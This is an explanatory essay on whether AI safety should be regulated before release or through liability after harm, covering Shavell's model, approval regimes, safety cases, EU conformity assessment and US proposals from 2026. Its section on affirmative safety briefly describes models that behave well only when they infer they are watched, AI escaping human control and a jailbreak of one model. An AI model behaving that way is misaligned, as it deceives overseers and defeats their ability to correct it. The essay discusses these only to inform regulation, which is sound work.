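# Regulating AI Safety Before or After Harm, and the Empirical "Third Way"

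## Rules before harm and liability after it: the basic choice

AI safety regulation is the laws and official practices governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the disagreement about it concerns timing. Under ex ante regulation, a developer must satisfy rules before it releases a system, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under ex post enforcement, the developer decides when to release, and can face lawsuits, fines, recalls and orders after a failure or a breach. Some writers would require developers to gather evidence before and after release, and would tighten or relax the rules based on that evidence, rather than rely on either approach alone. This approach, empirical governance, is sometimes called a "Third Way", a label that several people use for different proposals.

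American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for lawmakers. The bills cover subjects including deepfakes, biased decision software and AI systems that escape human control. The argument over whether to regulate before or after harm is sharpest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same frontier model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. Curl and Rozenshtein compare AI models to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what people do with it.

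To make a frontier model, a company trains a very large neural network on text and other data for weeks or months, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Before release, its staff and sometimes outside testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves, including when someone tries to misuse it. This is called pre-deployment evaluation. Companies tend to release a model in stages, first to employees, then sometimes to a few selected customers, and finally to the public. Many companies keep the model on servers they control and sell access to it, which lets them watch for misuse and change or withdraw the model later. Other developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. Nobody can recall those copies, so an order to withdraw a model can be effective against a company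 that runs the model itself but has very little effect once the weights are public.

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the usual legal tools by timing. Licences, testing requirements and limits on a model's capabilities are mainly preventive. Duties to report incidents or take down content respond to harm. Tort liability, which lets an injured person sue for compensation, does some of both, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. A fine for skipping a mandatory test also combines the two. The fine is ex post enforcement because it follows a breach, but the rule itself is ex ante, and the fine may come before anyone is harmed.

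The same authors think the choice of tool depends a good deal on the harm. Prevention matters most when the damage is irreversible or happens too fast for a court or an agency to step in, as with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But writing a preventive rule requires predicting the harm, which is hard for a general-purpose technology, and the rule may restrict a great deal of harmless activity. A legislature that waits can see what goes wrong and fit the law to it, but people suffer harm in the meantime.

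### One release under three regimes

Suppose a company has trained a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Both security teams and criminals would pay well for it.

Under approval regulation, which combines mandatory testing with a regulator's power to refuse release, the company has to apply to an agency and wait. It runs the tests the agency prescribes, or lets the agency's specialists run them. It also submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe in a stated use. Say the specialists find that a patient user can talk the model into writing working attack code within an afternoon. The agency can refuse release, ask for stronger safeguards and a second round of tests, or allow the company to sell only to vetted security firms. The delay may cost the company months of revenue, and hospitals that could have used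 the model to find holes in their networks have to wait longer for it. The protection also depends on the quality of the tests. If nobody thought to test for the real danger, the agency will approve the model anyway.

Under a pure liability regime, the company decides how much testing to pay for and when to release the model, without needing anyone's permission. Eight months later, a gang uses the model to break into the networks of forty hospitals, which have to cancel operations. Hospitals and patients sue. If the law applies a negligence standard, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their losses. The company will answer that the gang committed the crime and that other models could have found the same security holes. If the claimants win, they get compensation, and other developers learn more about what courts expect. The case may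 take years, and if the losses exceed what the company owns, the claimants will recover only part of them.

An evidence-led regime would also let the company release the model without permission at first. But the company would have to test the model beforehand, disclose the results, and report to an authority whenever the model caused harm or nearly did. The authority would then learn of the first break-in, at one small clinic, long before the gang reached forty hospitals. If many such reports came in, or if the company's next model crossed a danger threshold in testing, the company would face stricter duties, perhaps including approval before release. Some duties might lapse after a long period without incidents.

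The timing of control also affects who pays first. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that developers bear the cost of complying with ex ante rules and typically pass it on to consumers. Under an ex post system, victims bear the costs first and must then seek compensation through proceedings that may be slow and uncertain. People who cannot afford a lawyer may never receive it, and neither may a large group whose members have each lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

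### Shavell's four considerations

Economists often approach the choice through the work of Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), Shavell named four considerations that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), contains equations for the first three and a short discussion of the fourth.

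Regulation and liability give the decision about safety to different parties, so it matters what each party knows. A regulator that writes a standard has to know how dangerous the activity is. Under liability, the firm judges the danger itself, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to do so carefully. Shavell gives the example of a person cutting down a tree in the backyard, where no agency could know how likely that particular tree is to hit the neighbour's garage. In other cases the agency knows at least as much as the people it regulates. Everyone knows that speeding past a school is dangerous, and it may take epidemiologists to judge whether a substance causes cancer. A frontier developer knows far more than any official about how it built its model and how customers use it, while a government may know more about which groups are trying to obtain a weapon. On some questions,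 such as how a model will behave in situations unlike any its developer has tested, neither knows much. Shavell's model does not cover that case, because in it somebody always has each piece of the relevant information.

Liability also depends on the responsible party's ability to pay. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Such a party has too little reason to be careful, because every dollar of harm beyond its assets falls on someone else. Even a large firm can be judgment-proof if the accident it might cause is big enough. Shavell gives hotel fires, explosions and dam collapses as cases in which losses can easily exceed what the responsible firm owns. A safety standard avoids this problem because the firm must meet it to operate, however little it could pay after an accident.

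A firm with plenty of money may also avoid paying because nobody sues it. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source. A patient with lung cancer, for instance, may not know whether to blame a workplace, medical X-rays or neither, and the illness may appear decades after the exposure. In other cases, each of many victims may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Some AI harms raise the same problems. For example, a person who loses savings to a caller with a cloned voice will seldom learn which model produced the voice.

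Liability costs less to administer than regulation because a court examines a firm's conduct only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to examine it regardless, a point Shavell (2012) returned to in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. If proper care removes the danger altogether, a liability system costs nothing to run, since firms take care and nobody has cause to sue. For frontier models the advantage is probably modest. Few companies build them, so an agency would have few firms to inspect, though it would need scarce and expensive specialists.

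Shavell thought that societies had broadly followed these considerations, leaving the typical accident mainly to liability and directly constraining activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. He made this claim cautiously because interest groups also shape the law. Frontier AI does not fit neatly into either category. Developers' superior knowledge of their own products favours liability, while the possible size of the harm and the difficulty of tracing it favour rules.

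### An illustrative example

The judgment-proof problem is easiest to see in numbers. The following figures are illustrative and describe no real company.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $300 million precaution, such as a long programme of testing and tighter security, would cut the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce expected harm by $500 million (0.005 × $100 billion), so society would gain a net $200 million.

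But the firm has only $10 billion in assets, and a court cannot collect more than that. The precaution therefore saves the firm only $50 million in expected liability (0.005 × $10 billion). Because the precaution costs $300 million, the firm declines to take it. Higher damages would not change this decision, because a court that awarded $200 billion would still collect only $10 billion. The firm would need $60 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself, and even that figure assumes that victims are certain to sue and win. If they succeed only half the time, even a firm that could pay the entire $100 billion would decline, because the precaution would save it just $250 million in expected liability.

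A regulator can get around this by ordering every developer to take the precaution. But another firm's model may be much less dangerous, so that the precaution cuts its risk only from 0.1% to 0.05%. The precaution still costs $300 million but prevents only $50 million in expected harm, a net loss of $250 million. If the industry consists of these two firms, the uniform rule leaves society $50 million worse off than no rule, because it gains $200 million on the dangerous firm and loses $250 million on the safer one. The rule breaks even only when about 56% of firms are the dangerous kind.

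In this arithmetic, a 1% chance of losing $100 billion equals a certain loss of $1 billion. Anyone who thinks irreversible harms call for extra caution would value the precaution more highly for both firms.

### Why Shavell favours using both

Shavell's equations have the same structure as the example. Write x for what a firm spends on care, p(x) for the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h for the harm if an accident happens. Society does best when each firm chooses the x that minimises

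x + p(x) · h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

Here y is the firm's assets, q is the chance that victims sue, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is 1 and y is at least as large as h, the two expressions match, and liability leads the firm to take the right amount of care. Otherwise the firm acts as though the harm were smaller than it is. For example, the $10 billion developer acts as though a $100 billion catastrophe were a $10 billion one.

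The regulator cannot observe each firm's h. It knows only how h varies across the industry, so it has to set one standard for everyone, and its best option is to require the care that would suit a firm with average h. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. (Firms in the model differ in how much harm an accident would do, whereas the two developers in the example differ in how likely an accident is, but a uniform rule causes the same problem in both cases.) If society must choose between regulation and liability, regulation is better where firms are much alike, or where their assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough.

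But society can combine regulation with liability, so that each firm must meet the standard and also pay for any harm it causes. The more dangerous firms have more to lose in court, so they go beyond the standard. The regulator can therefore lower the standard, which spares the safer firms some wasted spending, and rely on liability to keep the dangerous firms careful. For this reason, Shavell favours joint use in many cases. Joint use also fits a general legal principle he cites, that a firm can be liable for harm even if it met every regulatory requirement.

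He adds a numerical example on a much smaller scale. An accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm depending on the firm, with every thousand-dollar amount equally common. Under regulation alone, the best uniform standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table gives his results for three combinations of a firm's assets and its chance of being sued.

| Each firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better tool, if society uses only one | Best standard if liability also applies |
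|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

If firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of being sued, the $70 standard affects only those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The others already spend more than $70 because they fear a lawsuit. If firms have assets of $60,000 and face a 50% chance of being sued, liability is so weak that no firm spends more than the standard requires, and combining liability with regulation achieves no more than regulation alone.

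Using rules and liability together is worthwhile where liability gives firms some incentive to prevent harm, and the strength of that incentive depends on how large the harm is relative to the firm's assets. A developer with $10 billion can pay in full for a $500 million accident, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it good reason to prevent one. The same developer would spend at most $50 million to halve the risk of the $100 billion catastrophe. The usual summary of Shavell, that he recommends a mixture, therefore holds best for harms that companies could pay for. For a catastrophe far beyond any developer's assets, his model implies relying almost entirely on rules, provided that the regulator knows what to require.

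Shavell also considered a hazard, common to all firms, whose size the regulator knows but the firms misjudge. In his example, firms expect it to add $10,000 to the harm from an accident, and the best standard alongside liability is $70. If the hazard really adds $20,000, the best standard rises to $81. If it adds nothing, the best standard is zero, because firms that overestimate the danger already take more than enough care. People who disagree about whether AI companies underrate or exaggerate catastrophic risk are in effect disagreeing about the size of this hazard. Regulators of frontier models, unlike the regulator in Shavell's model, don't know its size, and evidence-led proposals are an attempt to find it out.

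### Galle's case for acting earlier

Commentators after Shavell largely came to prefer ex post incentives because a government has better information once harm has occurred. Galle (2015), in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, argued that they had overstated the case. He grants that timing would not matter in a world of perfect information, fully rational people, and complete credit and insurance markets, since a firm would respond the same way to a charge today and an equivalent penalty later. But he argues that in real conditions ex post regulation can carry heavy and sometimes prohibitive costs, especially when the harm comes from limited-liability firms, whose owners lose at most what they have invested. An account of the article in The Regulatory Review, an online publication about regulation, adds that managers tend to discount future penalties.

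Galle accepts that firms differ and that waiting for harm reveals something about the differences. But he found in mathematical simulations that gathering even modest information beforehand sharply reduces the cost of those differences. In the example of the two developers, suppose a cheap preliminary test classifies each developer correctly 80% of the time, and the agency orders the $300 million precaution only for developers that the test marks as dangerous. On average, society gains $160 million from the dangerous developer (0.8 × $200 million) and loses $50 million on the safer one (0.2 × $250 million). The net gain is $110 million minus the cost of the test, compared with a $50 million loss under the uniform rule.

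Galle's argument is harder to apply to AI. His examples include obesity, banking risk and intellectual property, and he uses "ex ante" more broadly than most writers on AI do, to cover corrective taxes that a firm pays before or during a risky activity. A pollution tax is practical because instruments can measure emissions. No comparable instrument measures how dangerous a general-purpose model is, so for AI his argument is only as strong as the tests used to sort models by danger.

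Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, reach a related conclusion, but their concern is that courts make mistakes. If courts can wrongly hold careful firms liable, firms may avoid activities that would benefit society. It may then be worth gathering some information about risk in advance and using it to set safety standards. They argue that in some situations, firms that comply should be exempt from liability. This exemption contradicts the principle Shavell relied on, and would remove the incentive for the more dangerous firms in his analysis to exceed the minimum standard.

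Kyle Logue, a University of Michigan law professor and one of the scholars Galle had criticised, replied to Galle's article in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016). Logue argued that acting after harm has advantages in certain settings and that the best response to many problems uses both kinds of tool. He also argued that liability insurance converts tort law into a form of ex ante regulation. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has reason to set conditions and adjust premiums beforehand. If an insurer covered the whole $100 billion harm in the example, the precaution would cut its expected payout from $1 billion to $500 million, and it could afford to take more than $300 million off the premium of a developer that adopted it. Finding an insurer willing to write so large a policy would be an obstacle. A developer with only $10 billion to lose also has little reason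 to buy $100 billion of cover unless the law requires it, and a law that made insurance a condition of release would be ex ante regulation.

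## The case for proving safety before release

Supporters of approval regulation argue that money cannot put some harms right. A court can make a company compensate a hospital for cancelled operations, but it cannot compensate people who die in an engineered epidemic. Shavell's model also implies that liability gives a developer little reason to prevent a disaster if the damages would far exceed the developer's assets. Supporters therefore want a government to examine a frontier model before the public can use it.

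*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for treating frontier models more strictly than most software. A model may have dangerous capabilities that its developer neither expected nor noticed. Once the model is in wide use, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. And the model or its capabilities may spread to people who ignore the developer's safeguards. In each case, the authorities may learn of the problem too late to undo it.

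Supporters also think the burden of proof belongs on whoever creates the risk. A developer knows how it trained its model and what its tests found, while the public bears much of the danger. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, it would need most of its evidence from the company it wanted to restrain, and any gap in that evidence would favour release. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, proposes requiring developers to present evidence that they keep risks below limits set by a regulator. The paper draws on industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to its core less than once in 10,000 years.

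The same paper cites the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Parts had eroded in ways the design did not allow for, and Feynman argued that previous flights without a catastrophe did not guarantee that the next one would be safe unless engineers completely understood the fault. On this view, a developer's poor understanding of its own model counts as a risk, even if the model has behaved well so far.

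The burden of proof matters most when neither the regulator nor the developer understands the hazard, a case Shavell's model leaves out. Suppose months of testing find no way to make a model design a pathogen but can't rule one out. The developer may release the model if the regulator has to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe. Keeping the model off the market would also delay any medical research it would have sped up.

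### How an approval regime would work

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that the two parts of approval regulation, mandatory tests and the power to refuse release, reinforce each other. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines.) The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm would want for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. A firm with other products in development also has reason to behave well, because the same regulator will judge those products. That incentive should be strong for AI companies, which depend on a steady supply of new models.

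The law first has to define which models it covers. Anderljung and colleagues proposed covering foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) if they could have dangerous capabilities, since nobody knows whether a model has them before testing it. They suggested using the amount of computing power used in training as a first approximation. They acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, and that better data or algorithms can produce a leading model with less computing power.

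MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a concrete proposal for review before release, the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in November 2026. Before first releasing a covered model, and again before releasing a substantially modified version, the developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

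If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from an agency that never decides. It also means that an understaffed agency might only delay a dangerous model that it should stop.

A regulator has more options than yes or no. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four outcomes of an assessment, each with an invented example of a model:

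| Result of the assessment | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology | No extra restrictions under frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that can read and synthesise scientific papers as well as a person but cannot produce new insights | Limits on who may receive the weights, and close monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
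| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Identity checks on customers, limits on use and modification, and strict monitoring |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot adequately reduce | An assistant that can design new pandemic pathogens and order their manufacture | No release; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

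A regulator would still have reason to monitor a model after approving it, because people keep finding ways to make released models more capable, for example by training them further or connecting them to other software. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that developers repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and before large updates. If the new results were worse, the developer would tighten its restrictions on the model. This can work if the developer still hosts the model, but not if the weights are already public.

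They also considered requiring a licence to develop a frontier model, because a check at release may come too late. Thieves could steal the model during development, and the company's own staff may use it extensively before any customer does. To get a development licence, a company might have to secure its systems against theft and assess the risks before starting to train. Controls at this stage have precedents. Experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government and accept inspections.

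### Affirmative safety and the safety case

Affirmative safety requires a regulator to set how much risk is acceptable. The 2024 paper gives illustrative limits: 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons or for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. A usable rule would also need to specify the period each limit covers and whether it applies to each developer or to all of them combined. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year is much looser than the same limit over a model's lifetime, and ten developers that each just met it would together create about ten times the risk.

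*Affirmative safety* divides the technical evidence into what a model does, what happens inside it, and how its developer trained it. Evidence about behaviour comes largely from red-teaming, which means trying to make the model misbehave. It also comes from "sandwiching" experiments, in which a novice gives the model feedback during training and an expert later checks whether the model learned to do the task properly or merely to give answers the novice would believe.

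Behaviour alone may mislead, because a model that consistently follows instructions would look identical in a supervised test to one that follows them only when it infers that someone is watching. The paper suggests training models of both kinds, then asking the developer to tell them apart by examining their internal workings on inputs where their outputs match. It acknowledged that interpretability research, which studies those internal workings, had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. It also found few mathematical guarantees about the safety of frontier models. A developer would add evidence about its organisation, such as its information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency.

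A safety case uses this evidence to support a claim, with an argument connecting the two. For an invented example, suppose the regulator's limit for a catastrophic cyberattack is 1 in 100,000 per year. The company from earlier whose model is unusually good at finding flaws in software claims that selling the model only to vetted security firms keeps the risk below that limit.

The company argues that a catastrophe would require a criminal to gain access to the model (it estimates a 1 in 50 chance per year), then get past its safeguards (1 in 40), and then carry out a catastrophic attack before anyone stopped it (1 in 60). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in 120,000 chance per year, just inside the limit.

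Each estimate needs its own evidence. For access, the company submits the results of attempted break-ins by a hired security team. For the safeguards, it submits red-teaming results. About 120 independent red-teaming attempts without a success would support a figure below 1 in 40 with 95% confidence. For the last step, it submits results from exercises in which defenders tried to contain simulated attacks. Splitting up the claim makes it testable, because supporting a figure of 1 in 100,000 directly would take about 300,000 attempts without a success.

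A good reviewer would question the argument as well as the evidence. A gang skilled enough to steal access is probably also better than most at defeating safeguards. If its chance of doing so is 1 in 4 rather than 1 in 40, the overall risk becomes 1 in 12,000, more than eight times the limit. The company would then have to improve its safeguards or make a narrower claim, perhaps by selling to fewer firms. The calculation also omits any route to catastrophe that nobody thought of.

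### From licensing proposals to mandatory vetting

The idea of an approval regime for AI gained attention in the US in 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a congressional hearing that he wanted something like the FDA for large-scale AI releases. Anderljung and colleagues, who came from universities and think tanks as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published their paper that July. They recommended developing safety standards, giving regulators more information about AI development, and making sure companies complied, possibly through licences.

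They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Later advocates dropped much of this caution as models improved, particularly at cyberattacks.

US policy in 2026 was officially voluntary. According to MeriTalk, President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days to examine a frontier model before any other trusted partner received it. The order ruled out using the scheme for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches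 its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's most advanced models stayed suspended for nearly three weeks.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) uses this episode to argue for mandatory vetting, with models that fail kept from the public. He argues that the US already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before release, and that the most powerful AI models deserve the same treatment. Despite the think tank's name, his proposal is for ex ante review. He also wants evaluation to continue after release, which overlaps with empirical governance.

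In Sexton's account of the Fable 5 order, another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government had not systematically determined that Fable 5 was riskier than its competitors. When it lifted the restrictions, it did not explain what had made the model safe. He concludes that vetting would not give the government a new veto, because it already has one and uses it unpredictably. This is a good argument for a clear procedure, but it does not show that the procedure would judge models correctly.

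Sexton considers two kinds of body that could vet models before release. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates models companies submit voluntarily. He thinks its $15 million budget is far too small and asks for at least $100 million a year. The other is independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would license to check developers against public safety goals. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, takes the second approach. If one of these organizations found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether it should be.

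In the autumn, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

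CNA also describes a narrower draft that Anthropic privately offered lawmakers. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. Developers would have to test their models and have them independently evaluated, but the government would have to justify stopping a release. The American AI Security Act puts more of the burden on the developer, as advocates of affirmative safety want, because the developer generally has to satisfy the NSA first.

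### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to demonstrate compliance before release, although they can usually do so without asking an agency. The Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to the European Commission, a provider's duties before selling a high-risk system include assessing and reducing risks, using high-quality data, logging the system's activity, documenting how it works, arranging human oversight, and making it accurate and secure.

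A conformity assessment checks that a system meets these requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess themselves in seven of the eight areas of stand-alone high-risk use. They declare conformity on their sole responsibility, according to the Act's *Annex VI*, as reproduced by INNOQ. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes face recognition, a provider may assess itself only if it has applied the relevant European standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that the authorities have designated to check products. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

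AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added. A provider that substantially modifies any high-risk system has to repeat the assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, the resulting changes don't require a new assessment as long as the provider planned and documented them at the first one.

All of this is ex ante regulation, but most of it is not approval regulation, because no regulator reviews test results and decides whether to allow release. It also targets particular uses of AI, while frontier models have separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

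The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that June and July. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's press release on the law's adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*, and the European Commission's timeline. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

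The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing conformity, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies faced a deadline to prove that they met requirements before the standards for meeting them were finished.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, though special provisions apply to systems for public authorities. A private company's recruitment tool that went on sale in November 2027 might therefore never need a conformity assessment. Raposo (2026), one of the critics who wanted deeper changes, argues in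 *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the law still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

### Can regulators approve a model as they approve a drug?

Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that allow drug approval to work, and doubt that frontier AI meets them. The first is a clearly defined product. A molecule stays the same from the laboratory to the pharmacy, so regulators can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and even a small change can alter its risks. A regulator therefore has to decide which changes create a new model that needs its own approval. Reviewing too few would let dangerous versions through, while reviewing too many would leave developers waiting much of the time.

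Measurable risk is another condition. Drug regulators know many of the harms a medicine can cause, such as liver damage, and trials are often large enough to estimate how often each occurs. For frontier AI, experts may not be able to list the possible catastrophes, let alone assign probabilities to them. Red-teaming helps, but testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

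Regulators also need to know what companies are developing and testing. A drug company must register a new medicine before trying it on people, and hospitals, universities and outside statisticians usually take part in the trials. AI developers do far more of their work in private. Carpenter and Ezell use banking as a comparison, noting that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI model could also cause harm without being released if thieves copied and used it, whereas an unapproved drug is unlikely to harm anyone once the company abandons it.

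Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may be able to detect an unreported project. Evaluation methods may improve, and governments can learn from lighter rules first. US drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on the market, and gained premarket review later. But Carpenter and Ezell recognise that waiting for such lessons is dangerous, because the most severe AI harms might be hard to recover from.

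Advocates of affirmative safety could reply that ignorance about a model's risks is a reason to withhold approval, which follows if the only aim is to prevent catastrophe. But if no accepted method can show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000, a regulator that took the limit literally would have to refuse every frontier model, however useful. A regulator that wanted to approve any would have to rely on expert judgment and describe it as a probability. Sexton acknowledges this, calling a finding of safety "an assessment, not a scientific fact". The numerical limits are better understood as a way to make developers state their assumptions, so that other experts can challenge them, than as measurements like those in a drug trial.

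### Cost, political power and capture

Opponents of approval also object to the delay it would cause. Sexton acknowledges that companies release new frontier models within months, whereas agencies such as the FDA can take years to act. Even under the 60-day maximum in the American AI Security Act, a developer that released a major model every four months might spend half of its time waiting for decisions. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could become outdated and that burdensome ones could slow safety research.

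Supporters reply that an approval regime can be narrow and fast. It can cover only the most capable models, set deadlines for the agency, and help smaller companies with the cost of compliance. Sexton would also release models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. If a model could find software flaws, hospitals and power companies could use it to start repairing their systems while the review continued. Tiered release would be less helpful to an ordinary business that wanted the model for other work.

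Control over releases would also give the executive branch considerable power over a major industry. A president could use it to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety, a danger Sexton acknowledges. Private verifiers might make the evaluation more independent of politicians, but under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary would still make the final decision. Anthropic's draft limits executive power further by requiring a judge's order and barring other federal agencies from suspending a model. But it also sets a high threshold for intervention. If the evidence were too uncertain to show that a catastrophe was imminent, the model would be released, which is the outcome affirmative safety aims to avoid.

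Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues thought this more likely if officials lacked expertise and had to rely on developers for information. They suggested hiring more experts, consulting a wide range of interest groups, rotating staff, and making former officials wait before working for a company they had regulated. Private verifiers have a conflict of interest, because developers pay them and a lenient verifier may attract more customers. Anthropic's draft would forbid payment that depends on the result of an evaluation, but a developer could still choose a different verifier next time.

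Approval could also protect large companies from competition, since they can most easily afford the tests and paperwork. Anderljung and colleagues accepted this risk and proposed subsidies for smaller developers. But Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may be more feasible in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can keep track of them all. If so, keeping the market open to new developers would make approval harder to enforce.

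## The case for acting after harm

Because the harms of a general-purpose model are hard to predict, supporters of ex post enforcement would leave the judgment to courts, which can see afterwards who used the model, what output they received and what injury followed. Existing law also covers much of what people fear from AI. A company that sells a carelessly designed product, or lies about how safe it is, can face a lawsuit even without a law specific to AI. In the meantime, developers can experiment without asking permission.

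Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, applied this reasoning to a draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft identified possible harms and prescribed measures against them, which they thought a poor fit for a technology with so many uses. For instance, it required training data to be complete and free of errors. But a developer can check data for errors only if it has a good idea of the truth, and data that were accurate last year may not be accurate now. They proposed making liability the main tool instead. A firm that expects to be held liable for breaking the law has to know what data its system used and how to retrain it to fix the fault.

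### Permissionless innovation

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer makes a broader case for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without prior approval. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to show first that their products will not cause harm.

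Thierer's main argument is that precautionary rules limit learning. Engineers improve a design by finding out how it fails, and they make fewer attempts when each one requires approval. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can point to a product that never existed. Precautionary rules can also miss real dangers, since some failures appear only when people use the product. Once rules are in place, governments seldom revise them. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated.

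He wants AI companies to remain subject to the law, and lists tort suits, class actions, contract law, consumer protection and agencies' recall powers as existing remedies. He also accepts the strictest advance controls for some dangers, including harms that are highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he puts autonomous weapons in this category.

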